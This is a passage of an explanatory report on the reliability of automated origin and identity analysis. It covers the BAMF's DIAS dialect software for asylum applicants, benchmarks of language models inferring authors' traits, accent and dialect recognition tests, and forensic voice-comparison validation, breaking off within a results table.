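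0.15 × (1 − *p*) + 0.85 × *p* = 0.225

and *p* comes to about 0.107. Of 1,000 applicants, 107 would be making false claims and 893 truthful ones. The reports would fail to support 91 of the false claims and 134 of the truthful ones, so about 60% of the people with an unsupported claim would be telling the truth.

The software's recognition rate comes from test recordings, so it may not match the error rate in casework. Applicants may speak less typically than the people in the recordings, or be harder to hear on an office telephone. Some mistakes about dialect may also do an applicant no harm, if the official still thinks the result fits the claimed country. Manzotti treats the test score as a casework error rate, taking a recognition rate of about 80% to mean that the software gives a wrong result for around 20% of applicants.

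The assumption about false claims is probably worse. A Jordanian who claims to be Syrian will normally get a report that supports the claim, because the software correctly recognises Levantine Arabic. The same goes for a Moroccan who claims to be Algerian. DIAS is unlikely to detect a false claim when the person picks a country within their own dialect area, so it could easily miss half of all false claims.

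Changing that assumption makes little difference. If only half of the false claims fail the test, 52% of the people with unsupported claims are truthful instead of 60%. The next table, which still assumes that 85% of false claims fail, shows that the false alarm rate matters much more.

| Truthful claims that fail | Share of all claims that are false | Truthful people among those with unsupported claims |
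|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 17% |
| 10% | 17% | 37% |
| 15% | 11% | 60% |
| 20% | 4% | 85% |

All four rows produce the same 22.5% of unsupported claims, so that figure alone doesn't show which row is right.

In 2021, 7.7% of reports on Algerians, 5.6% on Tunisians and 4.5% on Moroccans failed to support the claim. False claims should fail at least as often as truthful ones, so the false alarm rate for each group can't have been higher than these figures. The 15% in the worked example is therefore at least about twice the actual rate for these North African groups.

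For Syrians, the share of unsupported claims was 30.9%, even though Levantine had by far the most training data. The published figures fit two explanations. One is that more people falsely claimed to be Syrian, because Syrians had a much better chance of protection than North Africans. DIAS would then have been detecting false claims as intended. The other is that Syrians speak in more varied ways than the Levantine model allows for, especially near the borders. DIAS would then have been wrongly casting doubt on refugees.

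### How reliable are the ticks?

All these percentages come from boxes that officials tick by hand. By November 2018 the BAMF had 6,285 reports on file, but officials had recorded whether the report supported the claim for only 2,333 of them. The German government attributed this mainly to the delay between the test and the interview. In 2023 it warned that the data were of limited reliability and refused to give absolute numbers for that reason.

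The 2018 answer shows that the ticks varied widely by office. Officials recorded 352 of 354 reports as supporting the applicant in Heidelberg, and 51 of 112 in Eisenhüttenstadt.

The Heidelberg figure is hard to reconcile with the recognition rate. If the software had misjudged 15% of those recordings, about 53 reports should have contradicted the applicant even if everyone had been truthful. The applicants' speech may have been unusually easy to recognise, but it seems more likely that officials there interpreted "support" generously or seldom filled in the box when a report contradicted the applicant.

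Half of the 468 applicants tested in Eisenhüttenstadt said they came from Sudan or Chad, and neither country's Arabic is among the five dialects. Heidelberg tested 510 people, only one of them from Sudan. The tables don't show which applicants in Eisenhüttenstadt had the unsupported claims, but a missing dialect model would produce this kind of result.

### Yemen and Sudan

The same problem may explain the strangest figures in the 2022 answer, those for Yemen and Sudan. The share of reports that supported an applicant's claim to be from Yemen fell from 91.3% in 2021 to 27.8% in the first half of 2022. For Sudan, it fell from 64.0% in 2020 to 53.8% in 2021 and 29.4% in early 2022. Yemeni and Sudanese Arabic had no models of their own, so the software could not return either as a result. At best, it would return a neighbouring dialect, such as Gulf Arabic for a Yemeni, and an official would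 accept that as close enough.

These percentages are probably based on very few people. The BAMF tested about 105 stateless people in 2021, but the table gives no percentage for them because there were fewer than ten results. The Yemeni percentages would fit 21 supported claims out of 23 in 2021 and 5 out of 18 in early 2022, although larger numbers are possible. The Sudanese percentages would fit 7 out of 13 and 5 out of 17.

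With numbers that small, the fall for Sudan between 2021 and 2022 could easily be chance. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as Yemen's less than once in 10,000 times. But the cases may not be independent, because a single office could have supplied most of 18 results. Heidelberg and Eisenhüttenstadt show how much results can depend on the office.

A wave of false claims is possible, but at least 70% of the Yemeni claims in early 2022 would have to have been false if the software still supported truthful Yemenis 91% of the time. The number of Yemenis tested did rise from about 50 in 2020 to about 470 in 2021, but the reports still supported nearly all of those tested in 2021.

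Retraining fits the facts better. The BAMF trained the models in 2021, and support for the best-covered nationalities then held steady or rose in early 2022 (to 70.7% for Syrians, 95.8% for Algerians and 97.0% for Moroccans). A model that fits Gulf speakers more closely may no longer classify Yemenis as Gulf speakers, and would then assign them to another dialect or to "other dialect". That could be a narrow improvement, since Yemeni Arabic is a different dialect. The harm would come if an official took "other dialect" as evidence against a Yemeni.

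Two facts count against retraining as the full explanation. Support for Sudanese claims was already falling before 2022, and the government hasn't said when in 2021 the training took place. Officials may also have changed their view of which dialects are compatible with Yemen, perhaps after new guidance. When the software has no model for a dialect, that judgement decides the result, and it could have shifted suddenly without any change to the software.

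Retraining is therefore the most plausible single cause of the fall for Yemen, but only the BAMF could confirm it. It keeps the recordings for ten years after a case is finally closed, so it could run the Yemeni recordings from 2021 through the 2022 models and see whether the results changed. The 2023 answer gives no breakdown by nationality, so outsiders can't tell whether support for Yemeni and Sudanese claims has recovered.

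Whatever the cause, the official recognition rate did not reflect the problem, rising from 80% to 85% while support for Yemeni claims collapsed. A test on five dialects can't show how the software performs on speakers of a sixth.

The gap was also foreseeable. By November 2018 the BAMF had tested 533 people who said they were from Sudan, more than from any other country except Syria, Algeria, Iraq and Morocco. The BAMF had filled a similar gap before. An early instruction, its *Sprachbiometrie DA AVS*, listed only Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf Arabic, while its reply to a freedom of information request (BAMF, 2022) also includes Maghrebi.

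### "Only an indication"

The BAMF's main defence is that DIAS doesn't make decisions. In its answers, the government repeats that a result is one indication among several, has no value as proof, and helps officials ask more precise questions at the interview. An applicant whose speech doesn't match the claim gets a chance to explain why.

The government also argues that the tool is useful because an applicant's dialect is often the only evidence of origin apart from their own statements. In 2018 it said DIAS had made many slower and more expensive expert analyses unnecessary, and it cited praise from users and an e-government prize as signs of success.

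Some errors are tolerable in a test that only prompts extra questions, and someone who has lived in several countries can say so in the interview. The test is also much cheaper than human analysis. DIAS cost €831,060 in 2021 for 15,052 tests, or about €55 each, while the Home Office paid roughly £252 for a human report. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, calls the BAMF's digital tools expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful, but that verdict also covers software that reads applicants' phones.

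Critics reply that an indication can still decide a case. If dialect is often the only other evidence, as the government says, there may be nothing else to contradict a wrong result. Verfassungsblog reports that the BAMF could not say how much weight the reports carry in decisions, and that it doesn't properly train its staff in how the software works or where it fails. Officials may therefore rely too heavily on the software. In 2018 the government had no information on how many adverse results ended in a rejection.

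Manzotti objects that DIAS comes before the interview, so the software's result is already in the file when the official first hears the applicant's account. The BAMF sees this order as the system's advantage, because contradictions come up while the applicant is there to answer them. Both could be right. An official who asks open questions about where the applicant has lived will learn something from a mismatch, but one who already suspects a lie may take every hesitation as confirmation. Comparing interviews with and without the report would show which is more common, but the BAMF doesn't seem to have done this.

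An applicant who wants a better test has few options. The German federal government says a separate expert analysis, with a new recording, is possible in exceptional cases. The staff instruction's examples of such cases are criminal offenders, people in detention, security concerns and court orders. They don't include ordinary applicants with an unusual dialect, so the official may have to decide using only the two-minute recording and the interview.

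The defence also doesn't explain the lack of error rates. Even an indication has to be tested on cases where the truth later became known, and the BAMF has some. According to the 2022 answer, its statistics can change because applicants hand in passports after the test. Officials could compare those passports with the earlier reports and count the false alarms separately for each nationality. The Home Office could do the same with its own reports. Even from an unrepresentative group, that count would be a much better guide than the recognition rate.

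Outside researchers should have done some of this work by now. The government announced scientific monitoring of DIAS in 2017. In 2018 it said that no monitoring was taking place but that it still planned some. In 2022 it said that it was preparing to involve a German university. TH Nürnberg, a university of applied sciences, evaluated the system in 2024. In June 2026 the results were still unpublished, and Verfassungsblog could find no release date. They do not appear to have been published since.

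### A shared European tool

Germany is still the only European country that uses such software on asylum seekers, but the BAMF has long wanted partners. According to AlgorithmWatch, the BAMF proposed a pilot project in 2020 to make DIAS part of a common language test. By 2022, Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were taking part in discussions and trials. The BAMF demonstrated the software in Norway and Switzerland but did not give it to anyone.

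The EU asylum agency (EUAA) has since taken up the idea. In its 2023 digital strategy, which Manzotti examines, the agency plans a common platform where an AI tool gives a first result and a pool of human analysts handles cases that need a closer look. Under the ten-year plan, the agency would begin by coordinating the member states and agreeing on standards, and would need a wider legal mandate before it could build the tool. The agency praises DIAS in the strategy for its "fast and reliable assessment", and Manzotti expects the European tool to draw heavily on it.

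Manzotti also expects officials to use the tool during the screening that new EU rules require before an asylum procedure begins. The screening regulation doesn't mention language analysis, but it allows only seven days for screening at the border and three inside a country, which would suit a two-minute test much better than a human analyst. An applicant who disputes the recorded nationality could have the objection noted on the form, but the regulation doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A false alarm could then send a person into a faster procedure with fewer safeguards before any analyst had heard the recording.

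Two levels make sense if doubtful cases reach the second one, but in Germany they seldom do. A shared system could also improve on DIAS by pooling recordings of varieties that are rare in any single country. Several states together might collect enough recordings of Yemeni and Sudanese speakers of known origin to build the missing models and test them properly. The countries in the BAMF's pilot tried out ways of exchanging recordings, but according to the Bundesregierung, the pilot did not aim to collect training data.

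## Benchmark tests of models that infer origin and personal traits

DIAS only recognises language varieties, and it needs a stock of recordings for each one. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be used without such preparation. Anyone can paste in a stranger's posts and ask where the writer lives, how old they are or what they earn. Inferring a writer's traits from text is called author profiling, and researchers have published many more test results for it than any government has for origin analysis.

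### How a profiling test works

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) set a pattern that many later tests follow. The team took 520 random profiles from Reddit, where most people write under pseudonyms, with 5,814 comments posted between 2012 and early 2016. Team members read each profile and recorded what they could infer about eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They also rated how sure they were of each label and how hard it had been to infer.

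The team then gave the comments to nine language models and prompted them to make three guesses at each trait, best guess first. For some traits, such as income, the model had to pick from a list, while for location or occupation it could write anything. An age within five years of the label counted as correct. If a free-text answer didn't match the label, GPT-4 judged whether the two meant the same thing, and a person checked any answers that still didn't match. The team put less precise answers, such as "Ohio" for someone from Cleveland, in a separate category.

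GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess matched the human label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its three guesses did in 95.2%. It worked about 240 times as fast as the human labellers and at a hundredth of the cost, without the forum names and search engines they had used. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%.

These figures cover only traits that a human reader had already inferred. Eight traits for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels. The team assigned 1,184 labels and tested the models on the 1,066 they were fairly sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160. GPT-4's accuracy on the rest is unknown, and the posts presumably gave fewer clues about those traits.

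The labels were also inferred from the posts, and nobody checked them with the users. When a second team member labelled about a quarter of the data, the two readers agreed on 222 of 246 traits (90%), and GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. The test can also count a wrong answer as correct if the reader and the model make the same mistake, such as assuming that a woman who mentions her wife is a man.

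Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on data from a 2018 competition that included each author's sex. Given 100 tweets per author, GPT-4 identified the author's sex correctly in 1,715 of 1,900 cases (90%), compared with 50% for guessing. The best specialised program in the competition had reached 82% on a different sample.

A model might also do well because it saw the test texts during training. To check this, the team gave several models the beginnings of 720 longer Reddit comments and asked for the rest. The models could complete almost nothing except web addresses, well-known jokes and other widely copied text. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain good results, although a model could still retain facts about a prolific user without being able to reproduce their comments.

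### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence on real people comes from *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), which used 208 Reddit users who had given their age or sex in the short tag beside their username. Users can lie in these tags, but the labels don't depend on a stranger's reading of the posts. Khan and colleagues first removed comments that directly revealed the answer. With Staab's simple method, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was right about 92% of the time, even though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for it. The scoring was generous, because an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

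Other recent scores are much lower. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that hides personal traits, first having a strong language model try to infer those traits from the unaltered texts. One of their two test sets has the same name as Staab's Reddit data but consists of question-and-answer pairs. It appears to be a set of invented examples that Staab and colleagues released in place of the real profiles, which they wanted to keep private. The other, SynthPAI, contains comments that language models wrote while playing invented users.

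| Trait | GPT-4 on real Reddit profiles (Staab) | Invented question-and-answer pairs (Shen) | SynthPAI (Shen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| Place of birth | 93% | 55% | 33% |
| Relationship status | 92% | 76% | 83% |
| Location | 86% | 59% | 33% |
| Age | 78% | 50% | 39% |
| Occupation | 72% | 57% | 71% |
| Education | 68% | 77% | 69% |
| Income | 63% | 74% | 75% |
| All traits | 86% | 65% | 61% |

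Khan and colleagues also tested three profiling methods on SynthPAI, and all of them got the place of birth right at least 92% of the time, compared with 33% here. Part of the gap arises because they accepted a correct but less exact place, such as the right country. Differences in the model, or in how much text it was given at once, may explain the rest, so the gap does not show that models have got worse. A benchmark score means little unless the scoring rule is reported with it.

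Tests on invented texts can overstate or understate how well a model would do on real ones. A model playing a 45-year-old nurse will probably produce text that fits a stereotype of one, and another model trained on similar stereotypes will easily recognise her. But an invented user may leave fewer accidental clues than a real person who has posted for years. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on Staab's invented examples, lower than on the real profiles.

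Counting an answer as correct if any of three guesses is right can also make a model look far better than it is. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred 2,166 traits from 240 invented conversations. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. For how often the person got social or emotional support, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 81.1% when all three guesses counted. The paper attributes that rise to the small number of possible answers. With five options, three different random guesses would include the right one 60% of the time.

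*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI assistants reveal about their own users. An assistant with access to a user's stored personal information answered routine messages, such as one about a hotel booking. A second model read only the reply and guessed at the user's health, religion or finances. For instance, a reply that requests a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies suggests diabetes.

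When the researchers told the assistants not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive trait in its replies, but the second model's first guess still identified the trait in 21% of cases, and at least one of its three guesses did in 25%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 15% and 16%. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the trait, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

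Two features of this design would improve other profiling tests. The guessing model could leave guesses blank, and the researchers repeated each task without the sensitive information in the assistant's memory, then subtracted the cases in which the guessing model still named the trait. But the leakage rate doesn't show how far to trust a particular guess. Someone who asks for a meal without pork may be Muslim or Jewish, or may just dislike pork.

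### Content and style

Much of this success probably comes from what people write about, and less from how they write. In one of Staab's examples, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre. This inference requires no knowledge of dialect, and a named tram line would work just as well.

Khan and colleagues provide some evidence that models don't infer traits mainly from spelling and grammar. Their system, which was somewhat less accurate than the simple method, records which posts led to each guess, typically about 3% of a user's posts. From those posts alone, a model could infer the trait 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. Spelling and grammar run through everything a person writes, so the random posts should have done much better if those had been the main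 clue.

Removing identifying details from text doesn't isolate style, because clues in the content can remain. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that removes places, people, organisations, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%, but the remaining clues still included both style and content. For example, one comment they invented to resemble the real ones, written as if from Singapore, mentions hawker centres as well as using the local sentence endings "la" and "leh", which are stylistic clues.

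This difference is crucial when checking a claim about origin, because the claim is itself part of the content. Someone who falsely says they grew up in Damascus can also mention its streets and food. A model that relies on such details will tend to infer whatever origin the person claims.

Researchers have come closest to isolating style in native-language identification, in which a model reads an essay in English and names the writer's first language. People who learn English as adults often carry over habits from their first language, such as its word order or literal translations of its idioms. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025), Uluslu, Kew and colleagues tested models on 440 essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers.

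The researchers added a misleading name and address to some essays, such as a Spanish name and a language school in Madrid to an Italian's essay. They added a national stereotype to others, such as a remark about drinking espresso at the bar. They instructed the models in the prompt to ignore such hints. They also tried removing names and places. In a third version, they used separate prompts to extract errors of grammar, word choice and idiom, and gave only those findings, not the essay, to the model that made the decision. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale where guessing would score about 25 and a perfect model 100.

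| Essay | Whole essay | Names and places removed | Extracted language features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| With misleading name and address | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
| With misleading stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

One sentence about espresso outweighed the linguistic evidence in an entire essay, so such a system would be easy to deceive deliberately. The models' explanations didn't mention the espresso sentence, and some cited grammar rules that do not exist.

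But the misleading hints don't show that the original score of 96.5 came from content. Removing names and places from ordinary essays barely lowered the model's score. Other cultural references may have remained, but all four groups wrote on the same topics. The version that used only extracted features probably understates what style can reveal, because an essay with few errors gave the final model little evidence. It made the most errors on Italian writers, whom it mistook for Spanish or French speakers. The share that style alone could identify is therefore probably between 74% and 96%.

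A newer method makes better use of the text. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, don't ask the model for an answer at all. They begin with a sentence saying that a learner whose first language is, for example, Turkish wrote the following text. The model then calculates how probable each successive word (or part of a word) of the essay is. The researchers do the same for every candidate language and choose the one that makes the essay most probable. In symbols, the score for language *ℓ* is

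S(*ℓ*) = Σ log p(*xₜ* | *ℓ*, *x*₁ … *xₜ₋₁*)

where *xₜ* is the next piece of text and the sum runs over the whole essay.

After names, places, nationalities and non-English words were removed, Llama 3.1 70B identified the writer's native language from nine options for 96.0% of 900 English exam essays and 92.0% of 450 essays from a learning website. For 270 transcripts of spoken English, it identified the speaker's native language from six options 84.1% of the time. Accuracy rose most steeply as text length increased from 50 to 150 words, which suggests caution about judging anyone from a short message.

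The exam essays have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. It also scored high on the other two collections, which were not public when Meta released the model, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the best published score on the spoken transcripts was already 83.3%, and the model beat it by two transcripts out of 270.

With this method, the difference between the scores for two languages estimates the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, a measure of evidence used in forensic practice. The estimate will be inaccurate if the model misrepresents how, for example, Turkish speakers write English. The paper reports how often the top-scoring language was correct, but it doesn't test whether evidence with a calculated ratio of 100 is really that strong.

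Even a perfect result would identify a writer's first language but not their country of origin. Native Arabic speakers, for example, come from more than twenty countries, including Syria and Egypt. The method also chooses from a fixed list of nine languages, so it would misclassify a native speaker of any other language, such as Korean.

### Dialects and accents in speech

Transcripts of speech seem to reveal much less about a speaker than a long Reddit history does. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the words of two podcast speakers and asked whether the two shared a trait. They report the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, so guessing would give 50%. For sex, GPT-5 mini had an error rate of 38% when the speakers came from different episodes. Results for age were close to chance, and those for accent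 were somewhat better than chance.

Sound should help models infer origin, and it helps a great deal in telling whole languages apart. *Geolocation-Aware Robust Spoken Language Identification* (Wang, Shim and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.7% accuracy on FLEURS, a standard multilingual test. It also notes that existing systems often fail to recognise different dialects and accents as one language. Asylum officials usually need to distinguish between varieties of the same language, which is harder.

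The clearest recent test of dialect recognition is a 2026 competition on Arabic. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026), in *NADI 2026*, collected new recordings from six countries, covering 18 city dialects. The competing teams knew only that the countries would be among 20 on a published list. The organisers' own baseline system shows how much the source of the recordings matters:

- On recordings from the same source as its training data, it named the right country 81.19% of the time.
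- On the new recordings, it was right 28.70% of the time.
- The best competing system reached 56.15% on the new recordings.

Random guessing among 20 countries would be right 5% of the time, so the best system had clearly learned something about dialect. But it was still wrong almost half the time, even though the speakers had no reason to mislead it. The drop from 81% to 29% also raises doubts about DIAS, because the BAMF kept the test recordings out of the models, but that doesn't show how well the software would work on recordings from another source.

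Research on language recognition has found the same weakness. In *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification*, Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to the acoustic conditions and found that a system's score under familiar conditions did not reliably predict its score under new ones. Training methods designed to make systems more robust did no better than ordinary training. An agency would therefore have to test a system in its own offices and on its own telephones.

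A system can also score well by learning voices. If every speaker in a collection uses only one language, and the same people appear in the training and test recordings, the system can recognise a person and name their language. Using different speakers for training and testing prevents this, but the system may still have learned to associate certain kinds of voice with certain languages. *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (2026) describes the TidyLang Challenge 2026, which addresses the problem by using more than 4,474 people who each recorded between two and ten languages, so recognising a voice is not enough to identify the language. A comparable test for dialects would need people who speak two dialects natively, and they are harder to find.

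General-purpose models that accept audio are so far poor at identifying accents. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), three of them had to choose among six English accents. They were right in 35 of 180 cases (19.4%), compared with 16.7% expected from guessing, and they answered "Mainstream US English" in 171 cases. The best of the three, Qwen3-Omni, correctly identified 25% of accents but 98.3% of speakers' genders. Two of the models, including Qwen3-Omni, transcribed all six accents about equally well, so they could recognize the words without identifying the accent.

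Asking a model to explain its answer may make the answer less accurate. In an example from *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025), a model correctly identified a speaker as Scottish. When asked for its reasoning, it changed its answer to American, partly because the speaker pronounced "like" with an *l* sound.

Some models decline the task. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports no gender score for OpenAI's GPT-4o audio models because they replied that they could not classify speakers. Their refusal may reflect how OpenAI trained them more than what they could do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96% on one set of recordings and 87% on another, but the authors didn't know whether Google had used the easier set in training.

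### Labels for accents

Accent guesses are scored against labels, many of which are doubtful. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) compares models' descriptions of accents with the speakers' nationalities. "Scottish" counts as correct for a British speaker, while "Hispanic" counts as wrong for a Mexican because it is too general. If a British citizen grew up in Poland and sounds Polish, a model that identifies the accent correctly would be marked wrong. Linguists warned asylum officials about this confusion between speech and nationality in 2004.

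Very broad labels are too imprecise to check specific answers. In *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), one speaker's accent has the label "South Asia", and the model answers that the speaker comes from southern India. The label can confirm the region but not the more specific claim, which is the one an official would notice.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues took many of their labels from other AI models that had listened to the recordings. To check these labels, they had three people judge 50 recordings for each trait. The majority agreed with the model on 98% of labels for sex, 88% for accent and 64% for age group. The near-chance results for age may therefore reflect bad labels as much as a lack of clues in the words. The people were judging by ear, so they could agree with a label that was wrong.

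### Small groups and forced answers

Benchmarks contain few speakers of less common language varieties, so researchers often merge those varieties. About 78% of the speakers in SPARC are labeled as having a North American accent. The rest fall into 15 other categories, none larger than 6%, so Tsaprazlis and colleagues combined them as "Other". This is statistically sensible, but it leaves no separate result for, say, Nigerian or Indian English. A program that called everyone North American would be right for 78% of these speakers and wrong for everyone else. The researchers accounted for this by using an error rate that gives no credit for guessing the majority.

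The six countries in the Arabic competition and the nine native languages also leave out many others. There is therefore little evidence on small varieties, and without it there is no good reason to assume the average result applies to them, as with DIAS and Yemeni speakers.

People who are unusual for their group face a similar risk. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census details about foreign-born New Yorkers and found that it could predict place of birth, income and sex almost as well as programs trained for the purpose. It had evidently learned which traits tend to go together. Relying on these patterns improves the average score but produces wrong answers about people who don't fit them.

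Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, chose three texts to expose this. A 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old had answered an exam question about happiness, and the teenager's answer was the most formal. Six models first had to match the answers to the writers. In a separate condition, they had to estimate each writer's age without seeing any options. The table gives the results for the teenager's text and the models' average stated confidence across all three texts in the matching task.

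| Model | Matched correctly | Estimated age correctly | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10% | 0% | 88% |

An estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Claude Fable 5 could usually tell which of the three texts the teenager had written, but it would rarely have recognised him as a teenager from his text alone. A test that supplies a short list of answers that includes the right one can therefore greatly overstate how well a model would do with an unknown writer.

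For five of the six models, higher confidence did not go with more correct answers. The least accurate model was the most confident. The study used three texts that Lee picked because they were misleading, so it can't show how often models misjudge people's ages. It does show that a model's stated confidence can't be relied on without checking how well it matches the model's accuracy.

None of the models in the matching task could answer that the texts gave too little evidence. An analyst following the British procedure can choose "can neither confirm nor refute". Benchmarks should offer models the same option, and report both how often a model abstains and how accurate it is when it answers. Otherwise a model that always guesses will look better than one that abstains when the evidence is insufficient.

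### From a privacy risk to a decision about one person

A company that profiles a million people for advertising can do well with a model that is right 85% of the time, even though the model will be wrong about 150,000 of them and the company may never find out which. A stalker may need only one correct guess. Average accuracy is a reasonable measure of such dangers. Counting the best of three guesses can also be reasonable, because someone looking for a target can follow up all three. InferPriv's rule of counting any one of five replies makes sense too, because a user can't take back a revealing message.

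An official deciding one case has a single answer and needs to know how often such an answer is right for people with a similar background. Staab's results don't provide that. A program that guessed all eight traits for all 520 users would give 4,160 answers. At GPT-4's accuracy, about 911 would match a label, 155 would not, and the other 3,094 would have no label to check against. The 911 correct guesses are a serious loss of privacy, but someone who received only one of these answers would not know which of the three groups it belonged to.

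The average also doesn't show how well the model distinguishes a particular pair of languages. Suppose a writer says her first language is Spanish, but the model classifies it as Italian. The 92% accuracy on nine languages includes easy distinctions, such as Spanish from Japanese, but errors are most common between related languages. She needs to know how often the model mistakes native Spanish speakers for native Italian speakers, and the 2026 paper's headline scores don't give that rate. An official would also have to ask whether something she wrote about, such as a year in Rome, had influenced the result.

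Such a result would be easier to challenge if systems showed their evidence. Two people rated posts that Khan's system had cited and randomly chosen posts, without knowing which were which. The cited posts supported the inference in 85% of their ratings, compared with 33% for the random ones. So a person could often see what the system had relied on and explain it, for example by saying that a post about rent in Toronto was about their sister. But the two judges disagreed in 28% of cases about whether the posts supported the inference.

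## Tests of claims to identify a speaker or author

A claim about identity singles out one person, whereas millions of people may share an age or a first language. Researchers have tested identity claims most carefully in forensic voice comparison. A practitioner compares a recording of an unknown speaker, such as a threatening telephone call, with one of a known speaker, often a suspect's police interview, and assesses how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion that the speakers are the same person or different people.

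*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) reports that people have called for forensic voice comparison to be tested under casework conditions since the 1960s. Courts seldom insisted on such tests. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) reports that judges in common-law countries have mostly relied on common sense and their own experience of recognising voices. Testing became easier from about 2000, when more practitioners began to state their conclusions as likelihood ratios, which are numbers that a tester can check against the truth.

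### Two hypotheses and a population

In voice comparison, the likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if one person speaks on both recordings with how probable it is if two different people do. The numerator reflects how similar the voices are, and the denominator reflects how typical they are of the relevant population, the group the unknown speaker would come from if he were not the suspect.

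The choice of population can determine whether a shared feature counts as evidence of a match. Suppose both recordings contain a man with an Australian accent. If the population is all English speakers, the shared accent seems like good evidence of a match. But if everyone agrees that the caller was an Australian man, the accent doesn't help identify him, because any other Australian man would have it too. Morrison and colleagues want practitioners to tell the court which population they used, because the court can't understand the result without knowing this.

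To validate a system, testers give it many pairs of recordings without revealing which pairs come from the same speaker. In each pair, one recording should resemble the unknown recording in the case and the other should resemble the known one, including in noise, telephone line and length. The system's training data must not include any of the speakers.

### How Cllr works

The usual score is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

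Cllr = ½ × [ (1/*n*) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LR*ᵢ*) + (1/*m*) Σ log₂(1 + LR*ⱼ*) ]

The sum over *i* covers the *n* same-speaker pairs, and the sum over *j* the *m* different-speaker pairs. Each pair adds a penalty, so lower scores are better. For a same-speaker pair, the penalty is almost zero at a ratio of 1,000, exactly 1 at a ratio of 1, and about 10 at a ratio of 1/1,000. For a different-speaker pair, the penalties are reversed.

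Two hypothetical systems each favour the correct hypothesis for 90% of same-speaker pairs and 90% of different-speaker pairs. One always reports a ratio of 9 for the hypothesis it favours, and the other always reports 1,000.

| System | Ratio reported | Cost when right | Cost when wrong | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 |
| Overconfident | 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 9.97 = 1.00 |

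The system favours a hypothesis nine times as often when it is true as when it is false, which justifies a ratio of 9 but not one of 1,000.

A system that always answered 1 would also get a Cllr of 1. It would leave the court's prior odds unchanged, so it would neither help nor mislead the court. The overconfident system scores no better, even though it is right nine times in ten, because its errors are so extreme. If it reported 10,000 instead of 1,000, its Cllr would be 1.33, and a court that accepted its ratios as reported would be better off without it. Simply replacing every 1,000 with a 9 would turn it into the well-calibrated system. Practitioners similarly add a final stage that uses recordings of known speakers to adjust a system's raw scores.

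### Ten systems on one case

Laboratories often test their systems on different recordings, which makes the scores hard to compare. Morrison and Enzinger (2016) therefore released a common set of recordings that reproduced the conditions of a real Australian case, in *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems*. Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022) describe the recordings in *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*. The unknown speaker is on a landline for 46 seconds, with other voices in the background. The known speaker is in an echoing interview room for 126 seconds, with a ventilation system running. The test set contains recordings of 61 men, which form 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs.

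Morrison and Enzinger's (2019) conclusion to the project lists results for ten systems, including these six. The middle columns split each Cllr into the part due to confusing speakers and the part due to poor calibration. The last column is the equal error rate, at which false matches and missed matches are equally common.

| System | Cllr | From confusing speakers | From poor calibration | Equal error rate |
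|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batvox 3.1 | 0.593 | 0.396 | 0.198 | 12.6% |
| Batvox 4.1 | 0.365 | 0.317 | 0.048 | 9.6% |
| Nuance 9.2 | 0.285 | 0.161 | 0.124 | 4.7% |
| VOCALISE 2017B | 0.267 | 0.239 | 0.029 | 7.0% |
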